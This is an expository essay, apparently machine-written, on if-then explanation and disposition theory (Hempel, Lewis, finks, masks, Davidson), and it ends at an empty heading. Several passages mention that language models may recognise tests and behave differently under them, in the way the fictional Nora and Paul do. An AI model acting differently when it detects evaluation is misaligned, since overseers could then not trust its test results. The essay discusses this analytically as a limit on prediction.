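# Can behaviour predict behaviour under the same conditions? If-then explanation and the limits of conditional prediction for agents

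## What does an if-then explanation of behaviour claim?

People explain and predict one another's behaviour largely with if-then statements, such as "if she is criticised in public, she goes quiet" or "if he has slept badly, he snaps at the children". A *conditional prediction* states what an agent will do if given circumstances arise. An agent here is anything that chooses among options, including people, animals and some computer programs. The circumstance in the "if" part of the prediction is the *trigger*. A *disposition* is a standing tendency to respond in a certain way to a certain trigger, such as honesty in a person or fragility in a glass.

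Chemists and physicists also make if-then statements, and theirs are reliable enough for engineers to use in building bridges. Agents are harder to predict because they remember and learn, they vary from one moment to the next, and some of them know that somebody is trying to predict them. Philosophers disagree about whether conditional predictions about agents can ever be as dependable as physical laws. Psychologists have measured how well behaviour on one occasion predicts behaviour on another. The question now also matters in practice, because companies test AI systems before release and have to judge from the tests how the systems will behave afterwards.

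Take two statements:

- If this salt goes into water, it dissolves.
- If someone asks him about the money, he lies.

If-then statements can explain why a crystal vanished or why a man denied ever seeing an envelope, and they can also predict such events. Their shared grammar doesn't show whether the statement about the crystal and the statement about the man make the same kind of claim.

### The covering-law schema

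The best-known account of what such explanations contain comes from two philosophers of science. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, treated an explanation as an argument whose conclusion is a description of the event. The premises are of two sorts, particular circumstances and general laws:

```
C1, C2, ..., Ck      particular circumstances
L1, L2, ..., Lr      general laws
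------------------------------------------
E                    the event
```

The line stands for deduction, so anyone who accepts everything above it must accept E. Hempel and Oppenheim also required that the laws be necessary for the derivation and that the premises be true and testable by observation or experiment. If later findings refute a premise, the explanation was never correct, however strong the support for that premise was at the time.

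The salt example fits this pattern easily. The circumstances are that somebody drops a crystal of table salt into a glass of fresh water at noon. The law is that table salt dissolves in fresh water. It follows that the crystal dissolves.

The circumstances of the liar's case are just as easy to state: he took the money, and on Tuesday his sister asks him where it went. A suitable law is harder to find. "Everyone who has taken money lies when asked about it" would let us deduce that he lies, but it is false. "Most people who have taken money lie when asked about it" may be true, but it would make his lie only likely. "He lies whenever anyone asks him about the money" would let us deduce the lie and might be true, but it is a law about only one man.

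A generalisation about one person may still explain what he does. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Hempel pointed out that Galileo's law of falling bodies explains things even though it mentions a particular object, the earth. He also noted that "this crystal is soluble" can be read as a single fact about one crystal or as the general claim that the crystal will dissolve whenever it is put in water. The statement about the liar is likewise general over occasions, though not over people. Explaining Tuesday's lie by his disposition therefore means claiming that he lies in response to questions of this kind, including on occasions nobody observed, as well as that he was asked such a question on Tuesday and lied.

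Hempel and Oppenheim expected the schema to extend to behaviour, and cited psychological explanations that rest on laws of learning and conditioning. They were frank about how much was missing. One of their cases was the collapse of American cotton prices in the autumn of 1946, which newspapers traced to a big speculator who sold out of fear and to smaller ones who followed him in panic. That account leans on regularities in how people protect their money, and nobody could state those regularities precisely. Hempel and Oppenheim also compared two incomplete explanations. When someone explains that a lump of sugar disappeared because it went into hot tea, anybody with a little chemistry could supply the missing premises. When a critic traces the peculiarities of an artist's work to a neurosis, there may be a real connection, but no one could have predicted the work from the neurosis. A good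 deal of the argument over agents comes down to whether the liar is more like the sugar or more like the artist. (Hempel later worked out a separate schema for rational action.)

Many statements about behaviour claim only that something usually happens, such as "he *nearly always* lies about the money". Hempel allowed for this with a statistical version of the schema, in which the premises make the event highly probable without entailing it. New information can weaken such an inference even if every earlier premise is still true, which can't happen to a valid deduction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* gives an example. Almost anyone whose brain goes without oxygen for several minutes suffers brain damage, so a man whose brain has gone without it probably has too. If we add that he spent those minutes at the bottom of a very cold lake, the probability falls.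 Likewise, learning that the liar's sister has already seen the bank statement could undermine a prediction that he will lie.

The philosopher Michael Scriven thought an explanation doesn't need a law. In his example, someone knocks a table with his knee, and an ink bottle tips over and ruins the carpet. He knows what ruined it, though he could not state one exact law that covers the case. Hempel replied that the explanation still implies that knocks of this sort generally have effects of this sort, and that a person who relied on "spilt liquid stains cloth" would be wrong about mercury, or about ink on a specially treated fabric. The dispute continues. Hicks (2020), in *Breaking the explanatory circle*, observes that nearly every account of scientific explanation has put laws among the premises, and argues for moving them. On his view, hops explain why the beer is bitter, and the law about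 hops explains why the hops explain the bitterness. Some law must still connect the hops to the bitterness. Scriven's case is persuasive partly because the carpet is already stained. Someone predicting what the next knock will do needs a reason to expect the same result.

### Explaining and predicting

Hempel and Oppenheim held that explanation and prediction differ only in timing. Someone explains an event by supplying the premises after the event is known, and predicts it by deriving it from the premises before it happens. They concluded that an explanation is fully adequate only if it could have served as a prediction.

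Hempel later split this into two claims and stood by only one, that every adequate explanation is a potential prediction. Scriven had objected that syphilis seems to explain a patient's paresis, since nothing else causes the disease, yet no doctor would have predicted it, since few syphilis patients develop it. Hempel answered that, by this standard, buying a ticket would explain why a man won the Irish sweepstakes. This answer seems right, although it has the awkward result that rare events often have no explanation.

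He left open to doubt the converse claim, that every adequate prediction is a potential explanation, and the standard counterexample makes it hard to defend. A rapidly falling barometer predicts a storm but does not explain it. The same is often true of behaviour. Suppose the liar touches his collar just before he lies. His sister can predict the lie from the gesture, but the gesture doesn't produce the lie. One piece of behaviour can be an excellent sign of another as long as whatever produces both stays in place. If he wears a T-shirt, his sister loses the sign even though he goes on lying.

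Hempel also pointed out that an astronomer who knows the laws and the present positions of the planets cannot derive next year's positions from those alone. The astronomer must also assume that nothing, such as an unexpected comet hitting Mars, will interfere in the meantime. That assumption is nearly always safe for planets, but less so for the liar, who may talk to a lawyer or start to feel guilty between Monday and Tuesday.

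### Laws and accidents

Not every true generalisation can serve as the law in an explanation. Hempel gave two that cannot: "All members of the Greenbury School Board for 1964 are bald" and "All pears in this basket are sweet". Both might be true without exception. But the first gives no reason to think that Robert Crocker, who is not on the board, would be bald if he were, and it does not explain why Harry Smith, a member, is bald. By contrast, the law that gases expand when heated under constant pressure does support the claim that the oxygen in this cylinder, which nobody heated, would have expanded if somebody had heated it.

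Nelson Goodman distinguished a *lawlike regularity* from an accidental one by its ability to support claims about cases that have not occurred. An accidental generalisation only describes a closed set of cases. If it covers the pears in a basket, for example, it gives no information about a pear that was never in the basket. Goodman added that observed instances can confirm a lawlike statement, so one may project it from the cases examined to the rest.

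Hempel considered several simpler ways to distinguish laws from accidental generalizations, but admitted that he had no fully satisfactory definition. The number of instances does not settle the matter, since a law about double stars with exactly equal masses would be a law even if the universe contained only one such pair. Laws can also refer to particular things, as Galileo's law refers to the earth. Goodman's test is useful, but it explains lawlikeness through "would have" statements, which are no easier to understand. Most people can still sort the clear cases without a definition.

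The liar is not a clear case. Suppose four people asked him about the money last spring, and he lied to all four. "He lied every time" is then true, but so far it only describes four conversations. It may be like the basket of pears, if all four people were his creditors and he would have told his wife the truth. Or it may be like the gas, if he would have lied to anyone who asked. The four lies fit both possibilities, and hearing his answer to a different sort of questioner would help more than hearing his answer to a fifth creditor. Anyone who infers a disposition from a record of behaviour faces this problem, and a longer record does not solve it if all the cases are alike.

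### Three meanings of "same conditions"

Conditional predictions carry a tacit rider: he will do it again *under the same conditions*. Taken literally this cannot mean that the very same event comes round again. Hempel made the point about the maxim "same cause, same effect": a particular event has its own place and date and happens once, so what recurs is always an event of some *kind*. Everything then depends on how much goes into the kind. Three answers matter for agents:

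- **Same described situation.** The words that describe the trigger fit both occasions: somebody asks him about the money.
- **Same situation and history.** The description fits, and the agent also comes to the situation with the same past: the same earlier questions, the same answers given, the same consequences.
- **Same complete state.** Everything in the agent and the surroundings that could affect the response is the same, down to memory, mood and tiredness.

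The differences hardly matter for salt. The description "in water" is incomplete, since salt will not dissolve in water already saturated with it. But the missing conditions are few and known to chemists, and they don't include the crystal's history.

Read as a claim about the same described situation, "if someone asks the liar about the money, he lies" is probably false. He may lie to his sister but not to the judge, or lie on Monday and confess on Friday because he is tired of lying. The description leaves out his *hidden state*, which is whatever inside an agent affects its response but cannot be inferred from the present situation. Adding his history to the description helps, but an agent with a memory cannot meet the same situation with the same history twice. When his sister asks a second time, his history includes the first time she asked.

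That leaves the complete state. If nothing in him or around him is left to chance, the same complete state must produce the same response. If chance plays a part, only the probabilities are the same. Such a claim works in classical mechanics, where the state of bodies moving under mutual gravitation is a short list of measurable quantities, their positions and momenta. Their colour and chemistry do not matter. Nobody has a comparable list for a person, and on any plausible list the complete state would hardly ever recur, so the conditional prediction may well be true and still be of no use to his sister.

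An if-then explanation can become empty if its conditions are too specific. Hempel imagined someone explaining the invasion of Russia by the generalisation that anyone exactly like Hitler in all respects, in exactly the same circumstances, decides to invade Russia. Only Hitler is exactly like Hitler in all respects, so the supposed law just repeats that he decided to invade. A conditional prediction about an agent therefore needs a description detailed enough for the prediction to hold but general enough to apply more than once. Whether any descriptions meet both requirements, and how many do, is largely an empirical question.

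### Three predictions that are easy to confuse

"He lied when she asked about the money" can be the starting point for quite different forecasts.

- **The same agent in the same situation again.** She asks him about the money next week.
- **The same agent in another situation.** She asks him where he was last night, or he finds a wallet in the street.
- **Another agent in the same situation.** She asks his brother about the money.

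"Same situation" here means a situation that fits the same description, since that is normally all a forecaster can arrange. Each forecast relies on a different generalisation, whether over occasions, kinds of situation or agents. When we predict that salt will dissolve, generalising from one crystal to another is so safe that nobody notices it, but generalising from water to cooking oil fails. With people, none of these generalisations is safe in advance, and success with one is weak evidence for the others. A man may lie about the money to everyone who asks for thirty years and be honest about everything else. He may even tell the truth every time he is asked a question that most people answer with a lie.

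Researchers usually report how well such forecasts do as a *correlation coefficient*, written *r*. Suppose someone counts the lies that a hundred people tell at work and at home. If those who lie more than average at work also lie more than average at home, *r* is positive. When the two counts are plotted against each other, *r* is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line, 0 if there is no straight-line relation, and −1 if they lie exactly on a falling line. The square of *r* is the share of the variation in one count that a straight-line forecast from the other accounts for, so an *r* of 0.3 accounts for 9 per cent. If both counts follow a bell curve and *r* is 0.3, then of two people picked at random, the one who lies more at work also lies more at home about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. At 0.8 the figure is about 80 per cent. A correlation describes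 a group, and it can be perfect even if everybody lies twice as often at home as at work, because people keep the same positions relative to one another.

Some of these agents are *language models*. A language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that takes in a text and computes how probable each possible next fragment is. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The text it takes in is the *prompt*, which may include a developer's instructions and the conversation so far as well as the user's latest question. Because the program usually picks partly at random, the same prompt can produce different replies. Unless a developer has given it stored notes, it starts each conversation with no record of earlier ones, so a tester can ask about the money in a thousand separate conversations without the earlier ones affecting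 its replies.

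## Can a disposition be stated as an if-then sentence?

To say that a man is disposed to lie about the money seems to be to say that he would lie if anyone asked. The *simple conditional analysis* turns this thought into a definition:

```
x is disposed to do R when S occurs
        if and only if
x would do R if S occurred
```

A simple definition says that something is disposed to give response R to trigger S if and only if it would give R if S occurred. A fragile glass, for example, would break if something struck it. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, gave the example of an irascible man, who would become angry if somebody provoked him. If the definition is correct, anyone who knows a person's disposition already has a conditional prediction about that person. Most philosophers who work on dispositions now think the definition is wrong, and in several of their counterexamples a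 forecaster who relied on the disposition would make a false prediction.

### From "if" to "would"

A glass in a cupboard has a size, a shape and a fragility, but its fragility seems to concern only what might happen to it. Early in the twentieth century, empiricist philosophers were suspicious of such properties because they wanted to translate every meaningful statement into statements about what people can observe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes Rudolf Carnap's attempt to do this for words such as "soluble". In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle argued that words such as "vain" describe how a person tends to act, and he wanted to explain those tendencies without positing hidden events inside the person.

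Carnap worked with the *material conditional*, the "if" of elementary logic, which is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. It cannot define a disposition, because every untested thing would satisfy it. A gold ring that never touches water satisfies "if it is in water, it dissolves", so it would count as soluble. A man whom nobody ever asks about the money would count as disposed both to lie about it and to tell the truth about it.

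Carnap instead proposed a *reduction sentence*: if x is in water, then x is soluble if and only if it dissolves. The dry ring no longer counts as soluble, but it doesn't count as insoluble either, because the sentence applies only to things in water. Carnap accepted that gap, though many others didn't. A forecaster can't accept it, because a forecast concerns a case that nobody has tried yet.

The word "would" solves this problem. On the standard account, "the ring would dissolve if it were in water" is true if the ring dissolves in all the possible situations where it is in water and everything else is as close as possible to the actual situation. It doesn't, so the sentence is false and the ring is not soluble. Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed the simple analysis in this form.

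### Finks

Suppose Nora is frank. When friends show her a bad poem, she tells them it is bad. But when she notices that somebody is testing her frankness, she says something polite and vague. Her colleague Paul flatters everyone, and gives frank answers only when he notices a test.

The philosopher C. B. Martin published the first well-known counterexample in 1994. A wire is "live" if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin imagined a dead wire attached to a device, the *electro-fink*, that detects a touch and immediately makes the wire live. The wire would conduct if a conductor touched it, so on the simple analysis it is already live, although it is in fact dead. The device can also run in reverse, making a live wire dead when a conductor touches it. That wire is live before the touch, although it would not conduct if touched. In both cases, touching the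 wire adds or removes the disposition.

Some philosophers objected that the reverse case is impossible without magic. They argued that if the disposition takes even a moment to vanish, the wire conducts during that moment, and the simple analysis still holds. Lewis replied that many responses take time to build up. He suggested defining the response as enough current, for long enough, to electrocute someone. An ordinary fast circuit-breaker can then do what Martin's device does, because it cuts off the current before the response is complete.

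Nora's frankness can be finkish in the same way. Suppose she is frank because she doesn't mind displeasing people, but a test frightens her so much that she starts to mind. A researcher is about to ask her about a poem, nobody else will speak to her today, and she would recognise the test from the wording of the question. She is frank now, but it is false that she would answer frankly if someone asked. Paul might be like the dead wire, if being tested makes him brave for as long as the test lasts. The researcher would wrongly conclude that Nora is evasive and Paul is frank. The same problem arises with language models that recognise tests.

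### Masks and antidotes

Mark Johnston's counterexample is a fragile glass inside protective packing. The glass would not break if struck, although it is as fragile as ever. The packing is a *mask*, which leaves the disposition in place but blocks the process that leads from trigger to response. Alexander Bird called the same kind of interference an *antidote*, after the medicine that lets someone survive a poison without changing the poison. Fara (2005), in *Dispositions and habituals*, collected everyday cases, such as wood that doesn't burn when heated in a vacuum chamber.

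It can be hard to tell a fink from a mask in a person. Bird (2004), in *Antidotes all the way down?*, considered an irascible man who thinks anger is a sin. If he takes a fast-acting drug that makes him placid, he temporarily removes his irascibility, which makes it finkish. If he bites his tongue, he stays irascible and masks it. Nora might also have a fully formed opinion of the poem and bite her tongue during a test. The researcher would hear the same polite answer whether she was holding back the truth or fear had already changed her, but a promise of secrecy might get the truth out of her in the first case and would probably do less in the second.

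Bird gave two reasons against repairing the definition by writing every antidote into the "if" clause, which would make a poison something that kills if it is swallowed when no antidote to any poison is present. First, nobody knows all the antidotes, and finding them would require knowing how each poison works. Second, the new definition explains too little. Dimercaprol is an antidote to arsenic but has no effect on cobra venom. If a man who has taken dimercaprol dies of a cobra bite, the venom killed him because it was poisonous. The new definition can't explain his death, because his blood contained an antidote to another poison, arsenic.

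Frankness has the same problem, since people are frank for different reasons. A promise of confidentiality may silence someone who is frank on principle but not someone who speaks without thinking. If "frank" meant "says what she thinks when nothing is present that would silence even one frank person", it could not explain why the second person blurted out a secret she had promised to keep, because such a promise can silence other frank people.

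### Mimics

A thing can also give the right response without having the disposition. In a story that Lewis largely credited to Daniel Nolan, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man who hates styrofoam comes running and tears it apart. The dish would break if struck, but it isn't fragile; the man only makes it *mimic* fragility.

Paul can mimic frankness without becoming any braver. He wants to please whoever is asking, and he works out that a frank answer will please a researcher who studies frankness. So he tells her the truth for the same reason he flatters everyone else. Anyone who thinks he is frank will predict his answers correctly until Paul meets a researcher who seems to want praise.

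Not every dispositional word requires a particular process. Lewis pointed out that we call HIV a lethal virus even though it kills mainly by weakening the body's defences against other infections. "Frank" seems closer to "fragile" than to "lethal", since we care why a person tells us the truth.

### Lewis's repair

Lewis thought that finks refuted the simple analysis but that a more careful conditional would survive them. When a glass breaks, the blow and some property of the glass together cause the breaking. He called such a property the *causal basis* of the disposition. A finkish glass has a causal basis that a blow would remove, so Lewis asked what would happen if it stayed:

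```
x is disposed at time t to do R when S occurs
        if and only if
x has at t an intrinsic property B, and there is a later time t′, such that
if S occurred at t and x kept B until t′,
S and x's having B would together cause x to do R
```

He added that B must be everything that x itself contributes to the cause. Otherwise a glass that had only half of what it needs to be fragile, and would gain the other half when struck, would already count as fragile.

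An *intrinsic* property belongs to the thing itself, so a perfect copy in other surroundings would have it too. Lewis argued that a disposition must rest on an intrinsic property, using the example of Willie, a weakling and a pacifist whose very big brother is strong and willing to fight. Anyone who bothers Willie gets hurt because his brother protects him, so the disposition responsible belongs to the brother.

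The causal basis of Nora's disposition is that she doesn't mind displeasing people. The table applies both definitions to Nora and Paul when the researcher is about to ask the question.

| Case | Frank? | Frank on the simple analysis? | Frank on Lewis's analysis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora, whom the test makes timid (fink) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Paul, whom the test makes brave (fink) | No | Yes | No |
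| Nora, who bites her tongue (mask) | Yes | No | No |
| Paul, who tells the truth to please (mimic) | No | Yes | Yes |

Lewis's definition handles finks but not masks and mimics. Lewis thought these remaining cases show only that we have described the trigger or the response too loosely. On his view, a poison is something that kills if swallowed *without its antidote*, and a fragile thing is one that breaks by a certain standard process. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a tension in this reply. If the packed glass isn't disposed to break when struck but a perfect copy outside the packing is, then the disposition depends on the packing, yet Lewis insisted that dispositions are intrinsic. Schlosser, in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, proposed a further repair for masks. Gebharter (2021), in *A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions*, still concluded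 that no conditional account handles all the counterexamples satisfactorily.

Lewis also considered a shorter definition, on which a glass is fragile if it would break when struck *and its intrinsic character stayed the same*. He rejected it because a glass can't bend, vibrate or crack, and so can't break, without its intrinsic character changing. Similarly, Nora couldn't hear the question if nothing inside her changed. An agent's complete inner state therefore can't stay fixed while a trigger affects it, so one has to choose which part to hold fixed.

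Lewis's definition therefore explains the word better than it forecasts behaviour. It correctly classes the timid Nora as frank, even though she will give the researcher a vague answer. To predict that answer, the researcher would have to know whether the causal basis of her frankness will remain when she is asked, and that basis is part of her hidden state.

### Is Nora frank at all?

Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defended the simple analysis by arguing that the counterexamples misdescribe the dispositions. On their view, a packed glass is no longer disposed to break when struck, but it is disposed to break when struck *without packing*, and the conditional that matches this second disposition is true. They could say that Nora is disposed to answer frankly when asked by someone she doesn't realise is testing her, not simply when asked.

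Lewis's best argument against this kind of defence is about a sorcerer who is fond of one glass from a production line. He does nothing to it but is ready to cast a spell that will toughen it the instant something strikes it. The glass is a perfect copy of its neighbours, which are fragile, so it seems it must be fragile too. The argument works well if Nora's husband kicks her under the table whenever he spots a test. It is weaker if she silences herself, because a perfect copy of her would do the same.

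Philosophers disagree about whether an object's own properties can interfere with its dispositions. Choi imagined an object with the microstructure of fragile glass and another internal property that would destroy that microstructure if the object were struck. He denied that the object was fragile. Handfield and Bird argued similarly in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks* that a person trying to follow a rule doesn't have a straightforward disposition to follow it if her own lasting, intrinsic dispositions get in the way. Lewis thought that one thing could have opposite dispositions at once, so on his view Nora could be disposed both to answer the researcher frankly and not to.

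Nora's answers can't settle whether to call her "frank, with an exception" or "frank when she notices no test", because we should predict the same answer to every question under either description. But a forecaster shouldn't call her "frank" without mentioning the exception.

### Habits and proportions

Perhaps the trouble is that a "would" conditional allows no exceptions. Fara proposed using *habituals* instead, sentences such as "Mary smokes when she gets home from work", which can be true even if Mary skips some evenings. A habitual is true if all its exceptions are permissible. On his account, if Nora speaks frankly when asked, and does so in virtue of some intrinsic property, then she is disposed to speak frankly when asked.

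Yli-Vakkuri (2010), in *Conditional and Habitual Analyses of Disposition Ascriptions*, argued that this changes little. "In every case except the permissible exceptions, she would speak frankly" means no more than "other things being equal, she would speak frankly", and we still need to know which exceptions are permissible. Fara could decline to analyse habituals further, but then masks are a problem again. If Mary's roommates confiscate her cigarettes every evening, she is still disposed to smoke when she gets home, but the habitual "Mary smokes when she gets home" is false.

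Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, proposed that x is disposed to do R when S occurs if x would do R in a suitable proportion of S-cases, where each case is a specific way for S to occur. They imagined a sturdy concrete block that would shatter if it landed on a particular corner at exactly the right angle. The block isn't fragile, because it would survive nearly every other fall. Their proposal also explains how one glass can be more fragile than another, since it would break in more cases. The proportion needn't be high. They called a man disposed to become violent in the evening even though he would do so on only about a third of evenings.

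A proportion, however, leaves open which cases are which. Suppose Nora and Paul each answer 100 questions, half of which they recognise as tests.

| | Frank answers to 50 ordinary questions | Frank answers to 50 recognised tests | Proportion frank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 50 | 0 | 50% |
| Paul | 0 | 50 | 50% |

Nora and Paul are frank in the same proportion of cases but differ in every case. This is possible only at 50 per cent, because Paul must be frank exactly where Nora is not. If two agents share a proportion *p*, they can differ in any share of cases from zero to twice the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. At 90 per cent, they can differ in at most 20 per cent of cases. We can therefore infer a good deal about single cases from a very high or very low proportion, but almost nothing from one near the middle.

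Even a 90 per cent rate of frankness can mislead if the exceptions have something in common. Suppose Nora answers 100 questions frankly, except for the 10 she recognises as tests. Her friends hear 90 frank answers out of 90, and the researcher testing her hears none out of 10. If she recognised 60 of the questions as tests, she would be frank in only 40 per cent of cases, though she had not changed.

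Manley and Wasserman count possible cases as well as actual ones, so the proportion doesn't depend on which questions Nora happens to get. But someone must then decide how much each possible case counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that there are infinitely many possible cases, and that most of the infinite sets we would need to compare are the same size.

Vetter, in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, accepted the central idea but objected that a "suitable proportion" can be almost any proportion. A typical fragile thing might break in at least 70 per cent of falls, but in less than 1 per cent of all the situations it could be in, including standing safely in a cupboard. Fred's third falls between these figures.

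She also described an object that has a 99 per cent chance of breaking in every kind of fall. The object is surely fragile, but it isn't strictly true that it *would* break in any of them. Her solution was to treat each case as a complete possible history of the world. This repairs the definition, but it can't help a forecaster, because a complete history already includes whether the object breaks.

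### Powers

Martin drew a more radical conclusion from finks than Lewis did. He argued that a conditional can match a disposition only if we add "other things being equal", and that we can't tell which things must be equal unless we already understand the disposition. On this view a disposition is a real power that no conditional can define. George Molnar and Stephen Mumford defended similar views. This has some appeal in physics because even spin, charge and mass appear to be dispositional, as Mumford pointed out in *Dispositions* (1998).

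Charge also shows why a list of conditionals might never be complete. The force on an electron from another charge is different at every distance, so a full list would be endless. Yet physicists can replace the list with Coulomb's law, F = kq₁q₂/d², where q₁ and q₂ are the charges, d is the distance between them and k is a constant. Frankness also has many triggers, such as bad poems, new haircuts and friends' fiancés, but nobody has a formula that could replace a list of them.

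Mumford used the electro-fink to argue that being disposed to do something can't be a matter of what would happen if the trigger occurred. Place (1999) replied in *Intentionality and the physical* that this argument rests on a mistake about the form of the conditionals, because causal conditionals don't have the form "if p then q".

A simpler objection is that a power that made no difference to which if-then sentences are true of a person would be useless for prediction. Suppose Nora and a twin would give the same answers in every possible circumstance, and somebody claims that only Nora has the power of frankness. No observation could count for or against the claim, so it can't improve a forecast.

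The objection is sound, but finks don't involve such a remainder. A live wire on a reverse electro-fink and an ordinary dead wire both fail to conduct when a conductor touches them, but only the live wire will conduct if someone disconnects the device, so a second conditional can reveal a difference that the first misses. If we call Nora frank, we suppose that one state underlies many of her answers, and we can then make new predictions, such as that she will be frank with a researcher who disguises the test. If she is also evasive with that researcher, this counts against the supposition.

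Bird argued that finks can't occur among the most basic physical properties. A fink needs time to act between the trigger and the response, and it can stop the response only if the disposition has to last through that time. A glass takes time to break because cracks have to spread through it. A basic property has no parts in which a process could unfold, so Bird concluded that its response must come at once or at the next moment. He left more open whether antidotes occur at that level, though he expected them to be rarer there than among everyday objects. Nora, by contrast, has to hear the question, guess why someone is asking and decide what to say before she answers, and something can interfere at every step.

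## Are there laws of action like the laws of physics?

John Stuart Mill thought there could be a science of human behaviour even if nobody could predict exactly what people would do. In *A System of Logic* (1843), he compared it with the study of tides. Physicists know the laws by which the moon and sun raise the sea, and predictions based on those laws are mostly right but not exact, because the coastline, the sea floor and the wind also affect the water. Mill pointed out that astronomy was inexact too until astronomers had explained the small disturbances in the planets' motions as well as their general course.

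Mill doubted that the study of people would ever get as far as physics. As Salmon explains in *Explanation in the Social Sciences*, he thought that too many unknown and perhaps unknowable circumstances affect what people do, and that even the known ones can be hard to measure. He still expected historians to discover rough regularities in conduct. Laws about how character develops would explain those regularities, and general laws of the mind would explain the laws of character.

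The comparison with tides somewhat overstates how predictable behaviour is. Tide tables work because the moon and sun account for most of the movement, and because a harbour keeps nearly the same shape from year to year and is hardly changed by each tide. Asking the liar about the money, however, may change how the liar responds later.

### Reasons and laws

Hempel thought that explanations of action fit the covering-law schema as well as explanations in physics do. Salmon gives his version for deliberate action, which runs roughly as follows:

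```
A was in a situation of type C.
A was disposed to act rationally.
Anyone disposed to act rationally will, in a situation of type C,
        always (or very probably) do X.
------------------------------------------------------------------
A did X.
```

"Rationally" here means only that people take suitable means to their ends. The situation includes what A wants and believes, and the beliefs may be false. A man who walks round a ladder because he thinks walking under it is unlucky can be rational in this sense. The liar can be too, if he wants to keep the money, thinks his sister will believe him and sees no better way to keep it.

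Dray, in *Laws and Explanation in History*, objected that this misses the point of giving a reason. One of his examples was Louis XIV's decision to take military pressure off Holland in the summer of 1688, which left William of Orange free to invade England. The historian G. M. Trevelyan called this the greatest mistake of Louis's life and explained it by reconstructing his calculation. Louis expected a landing to start a long civil war in England, during which he could conquer Europe at leisure. He was wrong about the English, but the withdrawal would have made sense if he had been right.

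On Dray's view, the explanation works because it shows that withdrawing was the appropriate thing to do as Louis saw matters, whether or not kings generally do such things. Louis need not have recited the reasoning to himself, but the historian must be able to follow it. If Louis had said that he withdrew because it was a Tuesday, we would know his stated reason but would not understand him unless we found out what he believed about Tuesdays.

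The two philosophers' schemas, which *Dray on Rational Explanation* (1966) prints together, differ mainly in one premise. Dray's premise is "the thing to do is x", while Hempel's is a generalisation about what rational agents will probably do. Hempel replied that Dray's premise can't explain why anybody did anything. If withdrawing was the thing to do, it would have been rational for Louis to withdraw, but people often fail to do what is rational. We also need to assume that Louis was disposed to do what his situation called for, and that assumption reintroduces a general claim about how such agents behave.

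Hempel seems right about this, and a forecaster needs his premise more than Dray's. But he also saw a difficulty for his own schema, because a situation may have more than one rational response. Suppose a woman may draw one metal ball from either of two urns. The first contains platinum and lead balls and the second gold and silver, in unknown proportions. She values platinum at 1,000, gold at 100, silver at 10 and lead at 1. If she is cautious, she chooses the second urn, because the worst she can get is 10, but if she is bold, she chooses the first, because she might get 1,000. Decision theorists have a rule for each policy. Two rational people with the same beliefs and values can therefore act differently, and we can't predict the choice from Hempel's generalisation unless "a situation of type C" includes how bold the person is.

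Some of Dray's allies went further and denied that reasons cause actions at all. Someone who cuts another person with a knife may be performing surgery, committing an assault or taking part in a ritual, or may have slipped, and we don't know which until we know what they meant by it. R. G. Collingwood concluded that the thought is part of the action, not a separate event that causes it. Peter Winch, as Salmon describes his view, thought the link between a reason and an action is more like the link between being a triangle and having angles that add up to 180 degrees than like the link between a cause and its effect. Winch accepted that someone who knows a society's rules can often predict behaviour reliably, but denied that such predictions rest on causal laws.

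### Davidson's argument

In 1963 the philosopher Donald Davidson gave the best-known argument that reasons are causes. A person can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose the liar wants to keep the money and also wants to spare his sister worry. Either wish would make sense of the lie, but perhaps only the wish for the money led him to lie. Davidson thought that the reason he acted on must be the one that caused the lie, since nobody had a better account of the difference between having a reason and acting because of it.

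This appears to favour Hempel. If reasons are causes, and causes fall under laws, there ought to be laws of action. In "Mental Events" (1970), Davidson accepted both claims and still denied that there are such laws. His argument has five steps:

1. Mental events cause physical events, and physical events cause mental ones. The liar's wish makes his lips move, and the sound of his sister's voice makes him think of the money.
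2. Whenever one event causes another, a *strict law* covers them. A strict law has no exceptions and needs no "other things being equal".
3. No strict law connects events described in mental terms, such as "wishing to keep the money", with events described in physical terms, and none connects mental events so described with one another.
4. The strict law that covers the wish and the moving lips must therefore apply to them under physical descriptions.
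5. An event with a physical description is a physical event, so the wish is a physical event.

Davidson called this position *anomalous monism*. It is monism because there is only one kind of event, and anomalous because events described in mental terms do not fall under strict laws.

Davidson held both that every cause falls under a law and that no strict laws connect wishes with movements. These claims are consistent because he distinguished events from descriptions of them, and a law may cover two events under some descriptions but not others. Suppose a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. Then the event reported on page 5 caused the event reported on page 13, but a meteorologist would look for a law about air pressure and wind speed, not page numbers.

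The hardest step to accept is Davidson's denial that strict laws link the mental and the physical. His reason was that we attribute beliefs and wants in groups, and try to interpret the person as broadly reasonable. Suppose neuroscientists find that people believe it is raining exactly when they are in brain state N. Then they meet a woman in state N who is hanging out her washing and remarking on the lovely dry weather. We would conclude that she doesn't believe it is raining, and drop the generalisation about N. As Stoutland explains in *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*, a generalisation that we must be ready to give up to keep an agent rational can't be strict.

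Hempel noticed that we can test a claim about what someone wants only together with a claim about what that person believes, and vice versa. If Henry believes the streets are slushy, he will put on galoshes only if he also wants dry feet. But Hempel thought we sometimes have good enough evidence about both to conclude that the person acted irrationally, for instance because he was tired or in a hurry. Davidson also allowed for this, though he thought we can recognise such a lapse only in someone who is mostly rational.

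Even so, the example of the woman with the washing shows less than Davidson needed. It shows that we wouldn't define a belief by a brain state, but leaves open whether anyone like her will ever exist. If state N and the belief always occurred together, neuroscientists would have a generalisation without exceptions. Davidson granted that such a generalisation might be true but denied that it would be lawlike, and many of his critics have found that denial hard to justify.

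### Which generalisations can be sharpened?

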